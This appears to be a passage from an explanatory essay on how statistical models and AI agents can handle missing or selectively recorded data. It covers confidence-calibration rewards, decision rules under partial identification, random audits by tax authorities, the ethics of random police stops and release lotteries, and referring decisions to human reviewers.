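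One application was to a study of coronavirus infections in Munich, which tested people in five rounds and had more missing results as it went on. On 1,000 simulated versions of the study, the network's estimates were more accurate than the raw figures or ordinary weighting. On the real data, the network put infections at 5.96 per cent in the third round and 11.73 per cent in the fifth, compared with 6.70 and 11.19 per cent from weighting. Nobody knows the true figures, so the real data can't show which method was closer.

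Another application concerned a French study of how coronavirus spreads at home. The study enrolled households in which a child had tested positive, so its data contain too many outbreaks that began with children. The usual statistical method treated households as if they had joined at random, and its estimates were biased in simulations with the real enrolment rule. The network, which had trained with that rule, recovered the true values in those simulations. The researchers knew the rule because it was part of the study's design, whereas a police force has no document describing which victims call the police.

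The third application shows what happens when the simulated selection is wrong. The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades, and some of them develop dementia and die before anyone diagnoses it. Arruda and colleagues trained one network on simulated data with these missed diagnoses and another on complete simulated data. On the real records, the second network underestimated death rates, while a standard analysis that also ignored the missed diagnoses tended to overestimate them. It is therefore hard to guess whether an unsuitable network's estimates will be too high or too low.

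To detect such errors, the researchers train a separate classifier to tell whether a dataset and the network's estimate for it belong together. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing. On the real Framingham data, the score was about 0.65 for the network that had learned about the gaps, which was not statistically significantly different from the simulation. The score for the other network was close to 1, which clearly indicated that something was wrong.

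Arruda and colleagues conclude that a wrong assumption about selection "does not remain silent", though they accept that the classifier can miss differences because it receives only a summary of the data. The equal-fit argument suggests a more serious limit. In the Framingham data, the gaps are visible, so data without gaps look different. But if a developer simulates districts where the police record about 80 per cent of thefts, and the real police record 40 per cent, District B's 400 records will look just like those of a simulated district with 500 thefts. The network will estimate 500 thefts, and the classifier will have no difference to detect.

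The developer can instead let the recording rate vary in the simulation, as Arruda and colleagues recommend for the unknown parts of a selection process. The network will then give a wider range. Its width depends on the rates the developer includes, and those need evidence from outside the network, such as a survey. In the Bogotá survey, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across districts. If those limits applied to District B, its 400 records would mean between about 1,200 and 3,100 thefts.

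### Rewards for stated confidence and abstention

Language models can also learn to express doubt through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for each. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess then scores no lower than declining to answer, so a model does best by always answering and gains no reward by saying that it is unsure.

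*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence, q, together with its answer, and adds a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the result. The reward can be written as 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the model's answers of a certain kind are right with probability c, its average reward is

c − c(1 − q)² − (1 − c)q².

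The slope of the average reward in q is 2(c − q), so the reward is highest at q = c. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time receives an average of 0.36 if it reports 60 per cent confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100 per cent. At q = c the average reward is c², so the training also favours the answer most likely to be right. The paper reports that this training improved both accuracy and calibration.

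Other methods score abstention above a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses p/(1 − p) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above p. A mistake loses 3 points if p is 75 per cent, and 9 if it is 90 per cent. Most earlier training fixed this penalty in advance, so a model could not adjust to users who needed different levels of reliability. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) lets the user state the confidence target in the prompt, and reports the first successful training of a single language model to follow different targets.

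Models already have some tendency to abstain when unsure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was as likely to abstain as to answer when its calibrated confidence was 77 per cent. But a model that takes police files at face value may be 99 per cent confident that District B has more thefts than District A. It will then answer, because its confidence is well above the threshold for abstaining.

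Whether reinforcement learning could create that doubt depends on who decides which answers are right. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer from documents or say that they don't know, checks each response against a set of acceptable reference answers. If a developer took the reference answers about theft from police files, a model would earn the highest reward by saying with complete confidence that District B has more thefts. Its calibration would be perfect by the developer's measure, even though the records leave open which district has more thefts.

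The developer could use simulated districts instead. Suppose that when one simulated district has twice as many records as another, it also has more thefts in 65 per cent of cases. The reward would then teach the model to be 65 per cent confident that the district with twice as many records has more thefts. A model could also learn to give ranges, using a reward like the scoring rule in *CausalDS*, which penalises both wide ranges and ranges that miss the true value. But the 65 per cent comes from the simulated recording rates, as it would in a prior-data fitted network.

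Surveys and random audits can supply real answers, though usually far fewer than reinforcement learning needs. Bogotá's survey covers 19 districts, which is too few to train a language model but enough to check whether one trained on simulations gives sensible ranges for a real city.

The reward also has to distinguish two kinds of abstention. A model may decline because it can't do a calculation, or because no calculation on the available data would give the answer. The user needs to collect different data only in the second case. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses another language model to sort responses into answers, plain abstentions and statements that the question lacks the necessary information. This judge is instructed to ignore whether the question really is unanswerable. To reward the right kind of abstention,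 a developer would also need to know which questions the data can settle. *CausalDS*'s designers knew this because they had built the worlds themselves.

### Whether AI can find better assumptions than people

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) doubt that the current kind of AI will handle missing data better than people do. They kept this view in their May 2026 revision.

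Dominitz and Manski start from the view that a large part of intelligence is the ability to draw up a realistic list of the situations that might be true. Someone who has to decide under uncertainty needs such a list first. If it is too short, the person is certain without good reason, and if it is too long, the person is ignoring things that people know.

Dominitz and Manski illustrate this with election polls. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had answered. With no assumptions, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Assuming that answers are missing at random gives a single figure, 54.4 per cent. A realistic range is narrower than the first range but wider than a single figure. To find it, pollsters need to know how people who ignore them differ from those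 who respond. Dominitz and Manski suggest that they could learn this from follow-up studies and election results.

Dominitz and Manski look at how machine learning researchers treat missing data. Most delete incomplete cases, fill in the gaps or reweight what is left, usually on the assumption that data are missing at random. Dominitz and Manski found no researchers using weaker assumptions that give a range of estimates instead of a single one. They also worry that very large datasets will make the problem look solved, because many researchers believe that including more features makes the missing-at-random assumption safer.

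Assuming that outcomes are missing at random can become less safe when an analyst accounts for more variables. Suppose a court releases 250 of 500 defendants who have jobs and 250 of 500 who don't. Among those with jobs, 20 per cent of the released defendants are rearrested, and 40 per cent of the detained ones would be if released. Among those without jobs, the rates are 40 per cent for released defendants and 20 per cent for detained ones. Overall, the rate is 30 per cent for both released and detained defendants, so an analyst who ignores employment can safely treat the outcomes as missing at random. An analyst who makes the same assumption within each employment group will predict 20 per cent for people with jobs and 40 per cent for people without, when the true rate in both groups is 30 per cent.

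Dominitz and Manski's description of machine learning is too narrow. They count the unknown results of treatments that people didn't receive as missing data, so methods that bound treatment effects should count as methods for missing data. Javurek and colleagues trained networks to do this, as did Bellot and Dhir, and both papers cite machine learning research on such bounds from before 2025. Machine learning researchers also have methods for data that are missing not at random. *Missing Data in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2025) compares two ways of filling gaps with neural networks. The one that modelled why values were missing had a mean squared error of 0.705, compared with 1.02 for the one that didn't. However, such a model needs an assumption about how values go missing, for example that each value's chance of being recorded depends only on the value itself.

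Bellot and Dhir's central claim is better supported. They prove that a network trained on simulated worlds can't use the data to choose between worlds that fit it equally well. For example, a network can learn that 400 records are compatible with both 500 and 1,000 thefts, and it can keep reporting both as more records arrive, but it can't learn from those records which number is true. A person with only the same records couldn't either, so the limit isn't specific to current networks.

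Whether a network does better than people therefore depends on which people it is compared with. Many of the Colombian officers ignored reporting rates even when they could see them, and most analysts assume that data are missing at random. A network that reliably reported a range would improve on both without having any new idea about the missing cases. Dominitz and Manski set a higher standard, which is to find credible assumptions that experts have missed, but they tested no AI system against it. They relied on published research, and they acknowledge that companies may have unpublished methods and that some future form of AI might succeed.

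A language model might help with assumptions, because it was trained on far more than one district's files. Its training data could include how often victims report theft in similar cities, or evidence that police forces record more thefts after introducing an online form. If the model estimated that police record between 30 and 60 per cent of thefts in District B, the 400 records would mean between 667 and 1,333 thefts. That range would be useful if it were based on good surveys from comparable places, but the model could produce the same range by making up a plausible figure, and nobody could detect the mistake from the district's own records.

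## How an agent can act when the records leave a range of answers

An agent that reports a sound range still has to decide what to do. Suppose a city uses an agent to plan 800 fire safety inspections. A large random survey found that 30 per cent of buildings in District A break the rules. Nobody has surveyed District B, but its files hold inspection results for 60 per cent of its buildings. Of those, 25 per cent failed, so from 15 to 55 per cent of all buildings in the district could break the rules. The inspectors will pick buildings at random within each district, and the city wants them to find as many violations as possible.

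If B's range ran from 32 to 55 per cent, all of it would be above A's 30 per cent, and the agent could send everyone to B without knowing anything more. It needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty only because B's actual range includes 30 per cent.

### Three rules for one decision

The table shows how many violations three plans would find. *Regret* is the number of extra violations that the best plan would have found.

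| Visits to A | Visits to B | Found if B's rate is 15% | Found if B's rate is 55% | Average, if all rates in the range are equally likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 200 |
| 0 | 800 | 120 | 440 | 280 | 120 |
| 300 | 500 | 165 | 365 | 265 | 75 |

Under the *maximin* rule, an agent chooses the plan with the best worst case. If it sends everyone to A, they find 240 violations whatever B's rate is. Moving any visit to B lowers the worst case, so the agent sends everyone to A.

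A Bayesian agent averages over a prior. If the prior spreads evenly over B's range, B's average rate is 35 per cent. The agent then expects 800 visits there to find 280 violations, so it chooses B.

Under the *minimax regret* rule, an agent chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Sending everyone to A has a regret of 440 − 240 = 200 if B's rate is 55 per cent. Sending everyone to B has a regret of 240 − 120 = 120 if B's rate is 15 per cent. An agent that must pick one district therefore picks B.

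It can do better by splitting the visits. If a share q goes to B, the regret is 200(1 − q) when B's rate is 55 per cent and 120q when it is 15 per cent. Raising q lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at q = 200/320, or 62.5 per cent. Manski gives a general formula for two options whose ranges overlap, with L and U for the lower and upper limits:

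share to B = (U_B − L_A) ÷ [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

Both of A's limits are 30, so the share is 25 ÷ (25 + 15), which is again 62.5 per cent.

### Arguments over the rules

Maximin suits a city that must avoid a bad year, for example because the law requires it to find at least 200 violations. But an agent using it would still choose A if B's range ran from 29 to 100 per cent, giving up as many as 560 extra violations to avoid the risk of finding 8 fewer. The statistician Leonard Savage objected to this pessimism in 1951, and *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats the criticism that the rule can lead to pathological choices. Maximin also gives no guidance when every plan ties, which *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) notes is typical when both options are uncertain and could be arbitrarily bad.

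Only the Bayesian rule uses a judgement about which rates within the range are likely. That is an advantage if someone has good grounds for the judgement, but Dominitz and Manski argue that with missing data there is often little credible basis for choosing a prior. A small difference between priors can change where every visit goes. An analyst whose prior for B averages 31 per cent would send all 800 inspectors' visits to B, while a colleague whose prior averages 29 per cent would send them all to A.

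Minimax regret requires no prior and accounts for both violations missed and visits wasted in B. Manski argues for splitting because each all-or-nothing plan risks one kind of mistake in full. Splitting guarantees some mistake but limits its size, here to 75 violations.

However, the split depends only on the ends of the range. If worse record-keeping raised B's upper limit from 55 to 95 per cent, B's share of the visits would rise to 81 per cent, even if nobody thought the rate was really that high. Adding an option that the agent would never choose can also change its decision. Suppose the city adds District C, where the rate is between 0 and 50 per cent, and the agent must pick one district. The largest regret is still 200 for A, but it rises to 280 for B, because B's rate might be 15 per cent while C's is 50. The agent now picks A instead of B, although C is the worst choice, with a largest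 regret of 440.

Several papers modify the rule. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) combines regret with a set of priors, for people who can agree on some beliefs but not on a single prior. It finds that the best plan can differ depending on whether it is chosen before or after seeing the data. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares the regret to penalise large mistakes more heavily, and finds that the best plan is always a split, however narrow the range. When the limits come from a sample, ordinary minimax regret can have many solutions, so people who agree on the rule may still choose different plans.

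Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that decision theory does not establish which rule is best. Maximin seems the hardest to defend for ordinary inspections, where one poor year does little lasting damage. It also produces no data from B, so the agent would face the same range next year and make the same choice.

### Doubt that more records can reduce

An agent can also postpone the decision and look for more data, but it needs to know which kind would help. So far the example has treated B's limits as exact. Suppose instead that the agent has read only 200 randomly chosen building files from B, of which 120 contain an inspection result and 30 of those results are failures. The limits are still 15 and 55 per cent, but they are now estimates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 10 to 20 per cent for the lower limit and 48 to 62 per cent for the upper.

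*Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to separate two kinds of doubt. The method considers every population that could plausibly have produced the data and works out the range of answers for each. More records of the same kind will probably not rule out the answers that fall within all of these ranges (the inner region), but they might rule out answers that fall within only some of them (the outer band).

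In District B, the inner region runs from 20 to 48 per cent, and the outer band covers 10 to 20 per cent and 48 to 62 per cent. A's rate of 30 per cent is in the inner region, so reading more files would not show which district is worse. If A's rate were 60 per cent, it would be in the outer band. Reading 10,000 files would then bring B's upper limit down to between 54 and 56 per cent, so the agent could choose A.

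Those 10,000 files would also widen the inner region, to between 16 and 54 per cent, because more data make the agent surer of the range of answers that fit the files.

Rahman and colleagues turn this into a rule with three possible actions. If the whole range is on one side of the point where the decision changes, the agent acts. If that point is in the inner region, the agent asks for a new variable. Otherwise, it collects more of the same records. The last two are a useful form of abstention because the user learns what to do next.

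The researchers tried the method on records of about 92,000 families to see how having more than two children affects whether mothers work. They estimated the share of mothers who would work if every family had more than two children. With 1,000 families, the inner region was 20 to 87 per cent, and with all 92,000 it was 14 to 87 per cent. The outer band shrank from a total of 16 percentage points to 4, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from hidden causes.

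They then added the sex of the first two children, because parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. On the full data without this variable, the effect on employment could be anything from a fall of 57 points to a rise of 36. With the variable and only 2,000 families, the inner region ran from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 22. Some of the narrowing may come from the smaller sample, since inner regions are narrower when there are fewer records. The range includes zero, so it doesn't establish a fall in employment, though Rahman and colleagues read it as suggesting one.

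The method requires a diagram of which variables affect which, and it handles only variables with separate categories. It also can't examine every plausible population, so the researchers used about 100 for each dataset. Missing some plausible populations can make the inner region look too wide, and an agent might then stop collecting records that would have helped.

### Random checks as a purchase of information

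In District B, the agent can get the right kind of data by sending inspectors to buildings chosen at random, but they then miss the violations they would have found elsewhere. Suppose the agent spends its first 40 visits, 5 per cent of the total, on random buildings in B before planning the other 760. Compared with visiting A, this loses at most 40 × (30% − 15%) = 6 violations. If B's rate turns out to be 55 per cent, moving the remaining visits there finds 760 × (55% − 30%) = 190 more violations than spending them in A.

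Forty visits give only a rough estimate of B's rate. If 14 of the buildings fail, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 22 to 50 per cent, which is not much narrower than the original range. But the agent only needs to know whether the rate is above 30 per cent. With the even prior, it should choose A for the remaining visits if 11 or fewer buildings fail, and B if more do.

| What the agent knows before it chooses | Violations found, on average |
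|---|---|
| Only the range, so it sends everyone to B | 280 |
| The results of 40 random visits to B | 297 |
| B's exact rate | 302.5 |

The last figure is a weighted average of two cases. There is a 37.5 per cent chance that B's rate is below 30 per cent, in which case the agent finds 240 violations in A, and a 62.5 per cent chance that it is above, in which case the agent finds an average of 340 in B. The 40 visits therefore provide about three quarters of the value of knowing the exact rate. They sometimes lead the agent to the wrong district, but mostly when the two rates are close, so it misses few violations as a result.

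A city needs to repeat the checks because buildings and owners change. If it always assigns a share of its visits at random, every district also has some chance of a visit. Corrections such as the one for the patrol urn require this.

### How tax authorities use random audits

Tax authorities have gathered information this way for decades. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) estimates from random enquiries that 55 per cent of small businesses in the UK under-declared their corporation tax in 2022–23. HMRC put the total shortfall at £14.8 billion, while its compliance work brought in about £0.1 billion. An agent that learned only from money recovered would have seen around 1 per cent of the shortfall. HMRC had previously projected the shortfall from earlier years, and the new random enquiries led it to raise its estimates.

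The results of random audits also depend on how staff carry out and record the checks. The share of small businesses found to be under-declaring was only 20 per cent in 2018–19, but HMRC has since improved this work. It says it can't reliably separate the effects of better measurement and worse behaviour on the figures.

TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) criticises the size of the sample, which was 337 businesses out of about 5.1 million. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many cases it contains, rather than on the fraction of the population it covers. A simple random sample of 337 would measure the share of businesses that under-declare to within about 5 percentage points. The amount of unpaid tax is much harder to estimate because a few businesses can owe a large part of it. TaxWatch gives HMRC's range for the shortfall as £9 billion to £23 billion. Tax Policy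 Associates' *Cash is our preferred method of payment* (2026) points out that random audits also miss people who have never filed a return. HMRC draws its sample from its own records, so it can't select a business it doesn't know about.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cut the yearly sample for its random audits from about 45,000 individual returns for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2021, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office. The IRS now uses AI models to help choose the returns. For 2021, it drew 1,500 at random from groups that the models had formed, so that every return had some chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because the models predicted that auditing them would raise a lot of tax.

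The first sample keeps the information that random audits are meant to provide. The second should recover more money, but later models trained on it alone would learn mainly about the kinds of return that earlier models already flagged. Having less data is also a problem. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low earners, and now includes fewer than 500. IRS officials have since warned that fewer audits of all kinds mean less data to train AI models, according to the news site FedScoop's coverage of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

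### When the checks fall on people

A fire inspection takes a little of an owner's time and protects the people inside the building. A tax audit burdens people more, and an honest taxpayer gains nothing from it. GAO's *Tax Administration* describes how the IRS tried to limit this burden when it selected about 47,000 returns for 2001. Staff first compared each return with information from other sources to decide whether it needed an audit.

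Random police stops are harder to justify. If 2 per cent of people carry an illegal weapon, officers would have to search about 750 people to estimate that share to within 1 percentage point, and about 735 of them would not have one. The people searched would not have agreed to take part, and a stop can frighten or humiliate them or lead to the use of force. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that police may not stop individual drivers at random just to check their licences and registration.

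A defender of random stops can answer that stops based on suspicion also fall mostly on innocent people. In one of the New York comparisons, officers found no evidence of the suspected crime in more than 96 per cent of stops. Random stops would at least spread the burden evenly, and they could show which offences officers overlook in groups they rarely search. This is a reasonable argument for replacing some existing stops with random ones, but not for adding more stops, which would increase the total burden in order to improve a dataset. Police can also learn a good deal from victim surveys without searching anybody.

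Random release raises a different problem, because it usually benefits the person selected but any new crimes would harm victims who had no say in the experiment. Suppose the example court released 40 of its 400 detained defendants at random. If the detained group's rearrest rate is 25 per cent, the police would rearrest about 10 of the 40, and the court would learn that it had detained about 300 people who would not have been rearrested if released. If the rate is 60 per cent, the police would rearrest about 24.

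Supporters of a release lottery can point out that detention without good evidence also harms people who did not agree to it, and that a defendant's freedom already depends partly on which judge is working that day. The comparison with assignment to a judge is imperfect because a lenient judge believes the person she releases should go free, whereas a court running a lottery would knowingly release some people its judges consider dangerous and keep others in jail whose cases were no worse.

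A court could limit the lottery to defendants about whom judges are undecided. Either decision would then be defensible, so the experiment would add little risk. But the results would apply only to borderline cases, and the court would learn almost nothing about the defendants whom every judge detains. Before running any lottery, a court should find out how much it can learn from the existing differences between its judges, because studying them does no new harm to anyone.

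### Referring the decision to a person

When an agent can't settle a question and can't order a random check, it can refer the decision to a person. This helps if the person knows something that isn't in the files. A local inspector might know that owners in District B refuse entry when their buildings are unsafe, which would make it more likely that the rate is near 55 per cent.

A manager asked to check the agent's choice may just open the same files. If 30 per cent of inspected buildings failed in district A and 25 per cent in district B, the manager may send everyone to A and think that this was an independent check. Suppose the agent and the manager each choose the right district 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they are right 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 84 per cent of the time when they agree. If the manager always draws the same conclusion as the agent from the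 same files, they are right only 70 per cent of the time when they agree.

A reviewer's experience can have the same gaps as the files, but a reviewer with different training can add more. The IRS had two groups of examiners separately review the same returns, from people with incomes above $30 million, and GAO reports that the groups generally identified different possible problems. The IRS also uses differences between the examiners who do its random audits to estimate how much under-reported individual income tax they miss, which raises its estimate of the total from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If all of those examiners overlook the same problem, the correction will not include it.

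People also find it hard to judge when to trust an agent. Dominitz and Manski worry that people will overestimate what AI can do and rely on it too much. Some of the Colombian police officers relied on it too little and overrode advice that had correctly allowed for unreported crime. An organisation can reduce both risks by asking reviewers for their own estimate and its basis before showing them the agent's estimate.

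The agent should also state what information is missing and what will happen until someone replies. For the fire inspections, it could tell the manager that B's rate is between 15 and 55 per cent, that the choice depends on whether the rate is above 30 per cent, and that 40 random visits would probably be enough to decide. If inspectors keep following last year's plan in the meantime, and that plan sent everyone to A, an unanswered referral has the same result as the maximin rule.
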